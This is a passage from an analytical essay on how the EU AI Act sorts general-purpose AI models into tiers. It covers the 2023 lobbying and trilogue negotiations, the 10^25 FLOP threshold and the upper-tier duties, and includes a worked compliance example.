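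In 2023, however, the tests were not good enough to serve as a basis for legal tiers. Google admitted that benchmarks were "still very nascent" and that capability was different from risk. A less capable model could be more dangerous if it was used in a sensitive area, or if its release allowed users to remove the safety filters. Bommasani, who had helped to design HELM, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, agreed that evaluations were promising but immature.

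A company could also influence its own results. It has a commercial reason to score well on mathematics or coding, but a regulatory reason to score badly on any test that would lead to heavier duties. Without committing fraud, it might lower its scores by testing the model with poor instructions or without the tools that customers would later connect to it. Bas therefore wanted third parties to run the tests, and wanted them to account for later fine-tuning and for programs that let the model act on its own.

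Google opposed mandatory outside testing of this kind. It warned that qualified testers were scarce, that they might see the secrets of competing companies, and that publishing weaknesses would help attackers. It proposed that providers disclose their red-teaming methods but not the results. The warning about publication is reasonable, but it does not apply to the confidential reports to a regulator that the Stanford group proposed for red-teaming. Google's crash-test analogy also supports sharing results with regulators, because a crash test would be of little use to a regulator if only the manufacturer saw the result.

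The voluntary codes had a similar problem. Google wanted them to settle which tests to use and which models were covered, because the technology was changing too fast for a statute. This is a fair argument against writing particular benchmarks into the law. But Google's proposal would have given companies a large part in deciding whether they belonged in the upper tier, and a company that disliked the result could have declined to sign. The legislators could keep the same flexibility by letting the AI Office choose and update the tests.

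### Openness

*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) calls for tiers based on transparency instead of size. The European AI Forum, which represents AI businesses in Europe, issued the statement on 24 October with three companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha, in response to the Spanish presidency's plan.

All providers would have to document their models, training and evaluations, carry out internal red-teaming and cooperate with the authorities. A provider that also published its model, its documentation of risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. A provider that kept its model closed would need a system for managing risks and would have to give downstream companies the information they needed. Outside testers approved by the AI Office would have to examine the model regularly before release, and independent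 auditors would check the provider's compliance afterwards.

The reasoning is that outsiders can study an open model themselves, whereas a closed one needs official inspectors. The argument has some merit. Bas, who opposed the forum's approach for the most powerful models, gives examples of independent researchers using open models to find flaws in training data and study how models work internally.

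For misuse, though, openness may well make a model riskier, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Bas argued that evaluating open frontier models before release was especially important, since the developer would have little chance to correct a mistake afterwards. He was willing to exempt open models below the frontier. In a note published by the Council of the European Union, the presidency later asked governments whether they could accept a similar compromise, an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

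The forum's definition of openness also left room for evasion. The forum criticized "open-washing", where companies advertise a model as open without really being transparent, but its statement let providers withhold material to protect intellectual property and business secrets and still count as open. A developer could perhaps have published very little and avoided all outside testing.

It was right that any fixed compute threshold would need constant updating. But it denied any correlation between FLOP and capabilities, a stronger claim than even Google made. It also associated FLOP with CPUs, although developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar chips.

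The forum's members had a commercial interest in rules that would weigh most heavily on closed American competitors. It is less clear how they would have gained from rejecting a compute threshold. The Future Society's December list of companies above 10^24 FLOP included no European ones, so a threshold at that level would have left Aleph Alpha in the lower tier. The company may have hoped to build larger models later. In its statement, the forum also complained about how burdensome the duties for everyone would be.

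### Comparing the bases

A workable tier should let developers find out before release which duties they have, and let the authorities verify the answer. It should also separate more harmful models from less harmful ones and be hard to evade. The table shows how well each basis for setting tiers met these criteria with the methods of 2023.

| Basis | Known before release? | Measurable? | Tracks harm? | Easy to game? |
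|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Yes, for example through a small subsidiary |
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Yes, if developers share their figures | Roughly, through its link with capability | Somewhat, by copying a larger model's abilities into a smaller one |
| Capability tests | Yes, but mostly after training | Not reliably | Fairly well, though capability is not the same as risk | Yes, if developers test their own models |
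| Demonstrated impact | No | Only in part, without a register | Well for everyday use, badly for rare misuse | Somewhat, by splitting use between versions of a model |
| Openness | Yes | Yes, once the law defines "open" | Weakly, and perhaps in reverse for misuse | Yes, by publishing as little as possible |

Compute does best as a criterion on the practical questions and is mediocre on harm, which matters most. Developers can game it through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Google cited such models as a reason to distrust FLOP counts. A law can reduce the problem by counting the compute used to produce the imitated material, as the Act's preamble later did for synthetic training data. A very large training run is also difficult to hide because it takes thousands of expensive chips, whereas an evaluator may never learn that a developer held something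 back in a test.

Impact, by contrast, comes closest to what the law is meant to address, but information about it becomes available late, and nobody was collecting it. The register would have cost little and would have been useful even if the tiers had depended on something else. In the recruitment example, an authority that found bias in one hiring tool could have used the register to look up all the other high-risk systems built on the same model.

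Legislators could combine several bases for the tiers, since no single one does well in every column. Compute figures are available before training, test results once a model exists, and usage figures after release. A law can presume that a model belongs in the upper tier because of its compute, let tests correct the presumption, and add models later if they become very widely used. Bommasani saw potential in such hybrids and reported that Parliament had recently suggested one. Bas also wanted other benchmarks besides compute, and the Stanford group would have accepted other measures if nobody could measure impact well enough in time.

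A hybrid design seems the best answer available in 2023, although it is more complicated and can still rely heavily on its most measurable part. The final Act has several routes into its upper tier, and Heim and Koessler describe the compute threshold as the most concrete of them.

### Objections to having tiers at all

Some organisations thought that tiers would weaken Parliament's text. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), from a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, called for Article 28b "in full", with additions. Developers would have to notify the authorities when they began a large training run, and outside assessors would check foundation models before they reached the market. This plan still relied partly on size, because someone would have to decide which training runs counted as large.

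The European consumer organisation BEUC found the proposed method for assigning obligations "unclear and complex" and feared that only systems from very large companies would be adequately regulated, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

Industry groups disagreed about regulating foundation models. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association whose members include developers of these models, wanted the Act to concentrate on high-risk uses and on sharing information along the supply chain. The Stanford group noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Each position suited the group's members. If a model's developer has few duties, the companies that build products on the model have to do more of the compliance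 work, and many of those companies are small.

BEUC's complaint about complexity applies most clearly to the Spanish plan, which used one measure for models and another for systems. Google made the same criticism and asked what distinguished a foundation model that was not "very capable" from an ordinary general-purpose system. A design with two classes of model and one list of duties for each would avoid most of this complexity.

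The fear that smaller models would escape proper regulation is harder to answer, because it depends on what the lower tier requires. Under the Stanford proposal, the recruitment company would learn where a little-used model's training data came from, but the developer would have no duty to examine that data for bias. Article 28b would have required every developer to do so. A tiered law can keep that requirement by placing basic data duties in the lower tier and requiring outside audits and dangerous-capability tests only in the upper one. Developers of small models would then pay somewhat more than under the Stanford plan, but much less than under Parliament's.

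## The bargaining over tiers, October 2023 to February 2024

By October 2023, Parliament and the Council still disagreed about whether a developer's duties should depend on the model itself or on a high-risk use of it. The Commission orally proposed a compromise at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. Foundation models in general would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and negotiators would consider further duties, such as outside audits, for an upper tier, according to a newsletter quoted in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023).

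Two weeks later, the Spanish presidency put a fuller plan in writing, with three categories instead of two. The plan is in an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October to the member states' ambassadors. The presidency called its ideas "landing zones" and left the legal drafting for later.

### Spain's three categories

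The lightest duties would apply to all foundation models. Before release, a provider would document the model and its training, including the results of its own red-teaming, and evaluate the model with standard tests. After release, it would give downstream companies information and let them test the model. It would also have to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from AI training and publish a summary of its training content. This was much less than Article 28b required. The recruitment company would have learned how its supplier had tested the model, but the supplier would have had no duty to examine its data for bias.

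"Very capable" foundation models were those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which their developers might not fully understand. Outside testers approved by the AI Office would regularly attack such a model before release and report the results to the Office. The provider would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including "systemic" ones, such as a danger to public health or disinformation on a scale that could harm democracy. After release, independent auditors would check the provider's compliance.

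The presidency proposed compute as the test for this category but did not give a number. The threshold would match the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that it would still identify the most advanced models when the law took effect. A provider whose model crossed the threshold would notify the AI Office, and could try to show that the model was not "very capable". The Office could also add a model below the threshold in exceptional cases, for example after a warning from scientists. The presidency admitted that the measure relied on very recent research that covered only language models, and wanted the Commission to develop better ones. It also suggested counting the high-risk applications built on each model, using the extra line on the registration form that Bommasani had requested in November.

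The remaining category covered finished systems. A general-purpose AI system would count as "at scale" once it had 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, meaning they were still open to negotiation. Providers of these systems would have the same duties on outside red-teaming and risk management as providers of very capable models.

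This category would have overlapped with the one for very capable models. OpenAI would probably have had to put both GPT-4 and ChatGPT through outside testing. A company that built a popular assistant on someone else's model would also have needed outside testing. The presidency conceded that it had not worked out how risk management for models would fit with risk management for systems.

### From near-agreement to deadlock

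The trilogue of 24 October made progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, and the negotiators planned to finish on 6 December. People familiar with the talks said the plan would constrain models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups (Gulf News). *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that Parliament had given up its demand for uniform rules.

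On 5 November the presidency circulated a draft that would require all providers of foundation models to document their models' performance and limits, and to show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which negotiators now called "high-impact", would also have to register them in the EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Two days later the presidency added a plan for the Commission to enforce these rules, which Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises.

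Parliament and the Council still disagreed about who should decide which models were high-impact. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, because so much depended on them, and had suggested combining several measures. Waiting would have given researchers time to improve their tests, but developers would not have known which duties to prepare for, and Parliament would have approved an upper tier without knowing its size.

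The talks broke down on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three countries have nearly half the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules, a minority that represents more than 35% of the population can block a law if it includes at least four governments, so the three needed only one more government to block the Act.

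### The case for codes of conduct

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They still supported the AI Act, but wanted developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct instead of rules in the law. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and the authorities could impose them later only after repeated breaches of the code.

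The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, describes the commitments as both voluntary and binding, which shows how hard the phrase was to interpret. A developer that published nothing would initially have faced no penalty.

The three governments mainly argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, "rather than in the technology itself". The recruitment example partly supports this, because whether a biased ranking harms anyone depends on the job, the applicants and how far the recruiter relies on the list. But under the governments' plan, a recruitment company would have had to meet the full high-risk requirements or face fines, even if it could not repair a bias in its supplier's model. The supplier could have ignored the code without immediate penalty.

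They also objected to "untested norms", a phrase quoted by Technology's Legal Edge (2023), a blog of the law firm DLA Piper. The tests were immature, which was a reason to keep technical details out of the law, but that does not justify letting a developer withhold documentation it already has.

Another objection concerned competition. A spokesperson for Germany's representation in Brussels said that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would hold back innovation, especially at the companies developing them (TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*). Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, warned that very large companies could cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha might struggle. This was a serious objection to Parliament's June text, which treated all developers alike, but a weaker one to the Spanish plan, whose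 heaviest duties would have fallen mainly on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha did

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, had close ties to the French government. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital economy minister, was a part-owner and adviser. According to TIME, he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a committee set up that September to advise the government on generative AI. O had helped organise an open letter in June in which more than 150 executives criticised Parliament's text, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. Mensch wanted regulation to "target applications, not infrastructure". In November the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, made the same argument and named Mistral as a promising company.

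Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, appeared with Habeck at a public event in October and said that foundation models needed no regulation. Habeck later joined the company's press conference on its $500 million funding round. The state of Baden-Württemberg was already using Aleph Alpha's technology in its administration. The company had also taken part in several official hearings on AI regulation. A spokesperson said it advised on how the technology worked and what lawmakers should consider.

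Aleph Alpha's written position was more moderate than its founder's. In the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, the company said it was "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach", although it objected to the compute criterion. A government that wanted to protect Aleph Alpha could therefore have argued for a different kind of tier.

This record shows that the companies had good access to ministers and that their statements closely matched the governments', but not that the companies caused the change of position. Kohn and van Neerven write that the governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, but they do not trace particular decisions to particular meetings. The governments also had their own reasons. In June Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions", and Germany planned to spend almost €1 billion on AI research over two years.

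The large American companies were lobbying too. Mensch told TIME that regulating only applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit American firms. But Google had asked for almost the same thing in October, which suggests that it did not expect the tiers to favour it.

### Replies from Parliament and outside

Parliament had rejected similar ideas before the joint paper appeared. On 14 November the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called the Council's apparent position "an absolute no go". The German conservative Axel Voss later said that Parliament could not accept the joint proposal, so opposition came from both the left and the right.

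The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued on behalf of small companies that build on other firms' models. It warned that without duties for model developers, these companies might have to fix flaws that were in the models from the start, and some would be unable to. It added that self-regulation had repeatedly failed to change the technology industry. But it shared some of the three governments' concern about start-ups. It proposed keeping the tiers and letting a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open model apply for exemption from certain duties. The DIGITAL SME Alliance also favoured requirements, so small technology firms were far from united behind Mistral.

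Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that exempting foundation models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public" (quoted by Stanford CRFM). The Stanford group noted that Parliament, Spain and the three governments all wanted developers to disclose information about their models. They disagreed about whether the law should compel disclosure, and whether the most powerful models needed anything more.

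Some industry groups sided with the three governments. On 27 November six groups, including the software association BSA, complained about unclear definitions and asked for "a process of co-regulation", in which industry and authorities would work out the rules together. The same day, Amnesty International urged the three governments to stop delaying the law. Agence Europe reported both appeals in *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

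### From code of conduct to code of practice

The Commission produced a compromise text on 19 November, a day after the joint paper. The text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and distinguished such models from general-purpose AI systems. The Act still uses both terms. All providers would describe their models in short standard summaries called "model cards". Models with systemic risk, initially identified by their compute, would form an upper tier.

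Accounts differ on how much the upper tier would have required. Kohn and van Neerven mention additional monitoring obligations, whereas TIME, which had seen the proposal, describes only a non-binding code of conduct. The proposal did not mention sanctions. Negotiators met on 21 November and used it as the basis for further talks, which was a setback for Parliament.

On 27 November Parliament's negotiators accepted a code in principle, but only alongside binding duties. All providers would have to give downstream companies the technical information they needed to comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, Parliament wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental standards. The presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, as Agence Europe reports.

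The presidency's own draft went further. In a second note from the Council of the European Union, dated 28 November, it listed obligations in the law and made the codes a way to show compliance instead. A provider that followed a "code of practice" approved by the Commission would be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations, while one that stayed outside the code would have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The obligations would therefore bind providers whether or not they signed. This was a considerable concession to Parliament, although the presidency told the governments that the obligations were "very limited".

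### The December deal

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI in a first session of 22 hours, then returned on Friday to argue about prohibitions, including limits on police use of facial recognition. They reached a deal just before midnight. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach prevailed on foundation models and that the Council had the upper hand on security.

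The table compares the deal, as Kutterer and Agence Europe describe it, with the presidency's two earlier plans. "All" means a duty applied to every general-purpose model, and "upper" means it applied only to the higher tier.

| Duty of the model's provider | 17 October | 28 November | December deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All | All | All |
| Information for downstream companies | All | All | All |
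| Respect for copyright, and a summary of training content | All | All | All |
| Model evaluation | All | All | Upper |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Upper, by approved outsiders | None | Upper |
| Regular independent audits | Upper | None | None |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Reporting serious incidents | None | Upper | Upper |
| Cybersecurity | None | Upper | Upper |

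Parliament recovered the duty of adversarial testing, which the presidency's November text had dropped. But the approved outside testers and regular audits, which would have been the main independent checks on what providers reported about themselves, were not restored. Providers in the lower tier no longer had a separate duty to evaluate their models, as they had in the November text, and only had to document the evaluations they did carry out. France, Germany and Italy got their codes, but as a way of meeting legal duties rather than replacing them.

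In October, user numbers defined a separate category of systems. By 28 November that category had been dropped, as Google had wanted, and the threshold of 45 million end users was also gone. Instead, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have entered the upper tier, even with little training compute, unless its provider could show that it posed no systemic risk. In December, user numbers became one of the factors for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to designate a model, along with others such as the model's size and the kinds of data it handles. The figure of 10,000 business users remained as a sign of wide reach.

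Making user numbers one criterion among several, rather than an automatic threshold, was probably an improvement. An automatic threshold would have put a popular but modest model through the same procedures as GPT-4, and the companies building on it would have pushed it over the threshold without its developer doing anything. With several criteria, the Commission can also consider what people use the model for. But the Commission has to act first, so a widely used model can stay in the lower tier because nobody has examined it.

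The deal still needed formal approval. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, endorsed the final text. Refusing would have been risky even for a government that disliked the rules on models. European elections were due in June, and reopening the negotiations could have delayed the whole Act until a new Parliament took its seats.

### Why 10^25?

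The negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to Kutterer. The upper figure had appeared in a prominent July 2023 research paper on regulating frontier models, as an example of a simple threshold, and in President Biden's executive order of 30 October. The Spanish presidency put 10^26 into the draft of 28 November, but the deal reached ten days later set the threshold at 10^25.

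Neither Kutterer nor Agence Europe gives a reason for the change, and Kutterer finds it unclear how the lower figure relates to the dangerous capabilities that the July paper addressed.

The change in definitions may explain why the threshold was set at 10^25. In October the presidency wanted to cover models *beyond* the state of the art, and a threshold that no existing model had reached would have suited that aim. The November draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models. The best models of the day would automatically meet this definition, but a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded them all. By The Future Society's December count, 10^25 was the highest round number that put any existing model in the upper tier, and 10^24 would have brought in several more companies. This is only an inference from the drafts, but it would explain the figure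 even if no scientific finding showed that risk begins there.

The lower figure did not clearly favour European developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, compared the two thresholds by cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral had done so for its new Mistral Large model, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. If the negotiators had mainly wanted to spare Mistral, they would have done better to keep 10^26.

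### Do tiers for models abandon the risk-based approach?

Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that sorting models by size or popularity was "a radical departure from the original approach". The three governments made a similar claim when they asked the legislators to regulate applications and stay neutral about technology.

Kutterer rejects the claim. She argues that systemic risks are by nature not restricted to one use, so a law that sorts only by use cannot deal with them. In her view, adding a category for them widens the range of risks covered but leaves the principle intact. She compares the result with the Digital Services Act's tiers for online platforms. She sees the information duties in the AI Act's lower tier as a continuation of the 2021 proposal's request that suppliers cooperate.

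The disagreement is partly about what "risk-based" means. The term can mean that a product's intended use determines its duties. In this sense the critics are right, because a model above 10^25 FLOP is in the upper tier whether people use it for hiring or for video games. The term can also mean that duties should increase with the danger. For the narrow systems that the Commission had in mind in 2021, the two meanings led to the same result, since a program that scores loans has one use and its risks follow from that use. The meanings lead to different results for a model with thousands of uses, because duties based only on intended use would not cover deliberate misuse. The second meaning seems closer to the purpose of a safety law, and tiers are compatible with it if the upper tier contains the more dangerous models.

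The critics have a better argument about how risk was defined. Google complained that the legislators had never clearly defined the risk they were worried about, and Kutterer, who defends the tiers, finds much the same fault in the December text. That text defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and systemic risk as risk "specific to" those capabilities. This comes close to defining advanced models as risky because they are advanced. The definitions may also leave out familiar problems, such as bias, that become systemic when a less advanced model is widely used. Kutterer expects this ambiguity to encourage providers to contest their classification.

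She finds a possible remedy in a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published under the Digital Services Act. The study assessed risk by combining the severity of the content with the size of its audience, so very harmful material could pose a systemic risk with few readers, but milder material only with many. The method does not transfer directly, because a model's output, unlike a post on a platform, is not automatically public. But it suggests that capability and reach should be assessed together. By that standard, a model that could help build a biological weapon might belong in the upper tier with a hundred users, and a mildly biased one only with millions. The December deal kept both factors but did not combine them. High compute triggers the presumption by itself, while reach matters only if the Commission decides to consider it.

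## The two tiers in the law adopted in 2024

The EU institutions signed the final text on 13 June 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). It keeps the two tiers of the December deal. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models belong to the upper tier. Articles 53 and 54 contain the duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 adds those of the upper tier. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

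### Duties of every provider

A provider must keep technical documentation on its model and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents, which depend on the model's size and risk profile. They include the architecture, the number of parameters, the main design choices, the training compute and the energy used. The provider must also describe how it obtained and selected its training data and, "where applicable", how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. The Act does not require these checks, only a record of any that were made. Parliament's Article 28b would have required every developer to examine its sources.

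The developer must also give a shorter set of information to companies that want to build on the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the tasks the model is meant for, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the origin and curation of its training data, among other items. The list does not include methods for detecting bias, although the company with the recruitment tool would need them most. The list is a minimum, however. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the information must also enable these companies to understand the model's limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act. The recruitment company could argue that it cannot assess its tool without the developer's results on bias. The developer could reply that those results are a trade secret, which the same paragraph protects. The Act does not settle who would be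 right.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under that law, developers may often copy protected works to analyse them, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The policy must include a way to recognise these opt-outs. Recital 106, in the final text published by the Council of the EU, extends this duty to models trained outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. Because this extension is in a recital, a provider that trained its model abroad has some room to contest it.

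Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Parliament had wanted a summary of the *copyrighted* material, but Hacker objected that a developer might have to make millions of legal judgements. The final wording avoids this problem because a developer can describe its main datasets without deciding which works in them are protected. The AI Office checks that the summary and the copyright policy exist, but does not check the training data work by work.

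A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the documentation available for ten years, and must resign and inform the AI Office if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. Recital 109 calls for simplified ways for small companies to comply, and excludes people who develop models for scientific research or as a hobby. This partly answers the start-ups' complaint about Parliament's text, though the recital does not define "simplified".

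### Duties added in the upper tier

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
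- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The provider may do the adversarial testing itself or use outside testers, since Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The provider must also add descriptions of its evaluation methods, their results and any adversarial testing to the technical documentation.

Under Recital 115, cybersecurity covers accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and ways around the model's safety measures, as well as outside attacks. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help design a weapon, the developer's usage policy and content filters would no longer protect against its misuse.

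The article is vague about how much a provider must do. It requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks but does not define an acceptable level of risk, a definition Bas had asked for in 2023. It also does not specify when a provider should delay a release. The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail for companies that sign it.

### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Because this standard is relative, the most advanced model always meets it, no matter how safe that model is.

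Article 51 refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for measuring capabilities but does not name a benchmark. Instead, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it.

The duty to notify also applies to capable models below the threshold, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer that used distillation to match the best models with only 10^24 FLOP would have to report its model, but it would first have to work out for itself that the model was capable enough to qualify. Compute is much easier to establish, so it will probably prompt most notifications.

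If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model that is not among the most capable, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
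- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the model's impact on the internal market through its reach;
- the number of registered end users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment. Providers do not have to report reaching the 10,000-user threshold.

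Autonomy may become more important in these decisions. With AI agents in mind, the European Commission has written that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. The mention of biological sequences has limited use because only general-purpose models can enter the tier. A specialised program for designing proteins stays outside it, even if it is dangerous. Bas raised this problem in 2023 about drug-discovery models.

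The Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt such acts when they are necessary to keep up with the state of the art, though the Commission decides when they are necessary. A change might be needed, for example, because better algorithms have made compute a poorer guide to a model's capabilities.

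### One model, from plan to decision

Suppose a company in Lisbon plans a language model for public administrations, with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. The main training run would take:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just below the threshold. But the company also plans to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate synthetic training data and 3 × 10^23 for fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows that both count, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

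On 1 March the company approves the plan and reserves the processors. It then knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even though training will last until the summer. *Recital 112*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that the deadline is early because developers allocate compute well in advance and the AI Office can use the time to prepare. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, therefore recommends estimating total compute before a large run begins.

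The company wants to stay in the lower tier, so it sends a rebuttal with its notification. The company argues that much of the compute will go to training on the EU's smaller languages, and that the model will therefore be weaker than the leading models in science and programming. It also says it has removed material on pathogens and hacking from the training data.

The early deadline makes both claims hard to prove. Article 52 lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", which in this case is due months before the finished model can be tested. The provider can submit results from an older, smaller model and a forecast for the new one. It could send test results later, but the article does not oblige the Commission to wait for them.

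The claim about languages concerns capability. Article 52 does not mention this kind of argument, because it is worded for models that meet the capability condition and covers only whether they pose systemic risks. Still, the compute threshold creates only a presumption, which good evidence can normally rebut, so the Commission ought to consider the claim.

Besides pathogens and hacking, the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks such as major accidents, discrimination, disinformation and models that copy themselves. The company has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks, and its claim fails if the evidence is inconclusive.

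If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the model is in the upper tier and belongs on the Commission's public list of such models. The company has to carry out the evaluations, in particular before release, and meet the other duties of Article 55. Article 52 lets a provider ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", but only if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII. Read literally, this excludes a company that reported its own model and had its rebuttal rejected. This looks like an oversight, since new test results would be equally relevant in both cases. The company could still challenge the decision in the EU courts.

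If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the company has only the duties of the lower tier. But the Commission can still designate the model later, for example if the model gains new tools or thousands of business customers. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not suspend the upper-tier duties in the meantime, so the company would be wise to prepare for a rejection.

### The open-source exemption

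A model's tier matters even more if the company wants to let anyone download it. In the lower tier, an open-source provider does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, and one based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, though it may require them to credit the original provider and share their own versions on comparable terms. Recital 103 excludes providers that make money from the model, for example by charging for technical support or collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. These conditions are stricter than those of the European AI Forum, which would have let companies withhold material as business secrets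 and still call their models open.

Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. Recital 104 explains that releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. The model's weights are numbers, and outsiders cannot read a list of sources directly from them.

The exemption leaves the recruitment company with fewer rights if it chooses an open model. The company can freely test the model and retrain it to reduce bias, but it cannot demand that the developer explain how the data was curated. It has to rely on the public summary and whatever else the developer published. This seems a fair compromise for a small developer that earns nothing from its model. It is harder to justify for a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other products, and the Act does not clearly separate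 the two cases.

The open-source exemption does not cover the upper tier because openness justifies requiring less disclosure but does not make a dangerous model safer. Since a developer cannot recall a downloaded model, Recital 112 treats early notification as especially important for open-source releases. If the Lisbon company's rebuttal failed, it would have to write the documentation after all, and evaluate the model while it could still decide not to release it.

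Some upper-tier duties fit open models badly. Protecting weights from theft makes sense before release, but not once anyone can download them. The developer also cannot directly see what happens on other people's computers, so it will learn of many serious incidents only if somebody tells it. These problems are a reason to evaluate open models especially carefully before release, rather than to exempt them from evaluation.

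### Is capability enough?

The Lisbon company's case depends partly on an unsettled legal question, which is whether a model belongs in the upper tier just because it is highly capable or must also pose a risk that meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Article 51 uses those same capabilities to determine which models pose systemic risk.

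Article 51 supports the view that capability alone is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. A model "shall be classified" this way if it meets *any* of the listed conditions, and high-impact capabilities are one of them. Recital 111 is even clearer, since under it a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has either such capabilities or a significant impact through its reach. This view also has a practical basis, because the harms that worried legislators most might never have happened before, and an authority that had to prove them in advance would often act too late.

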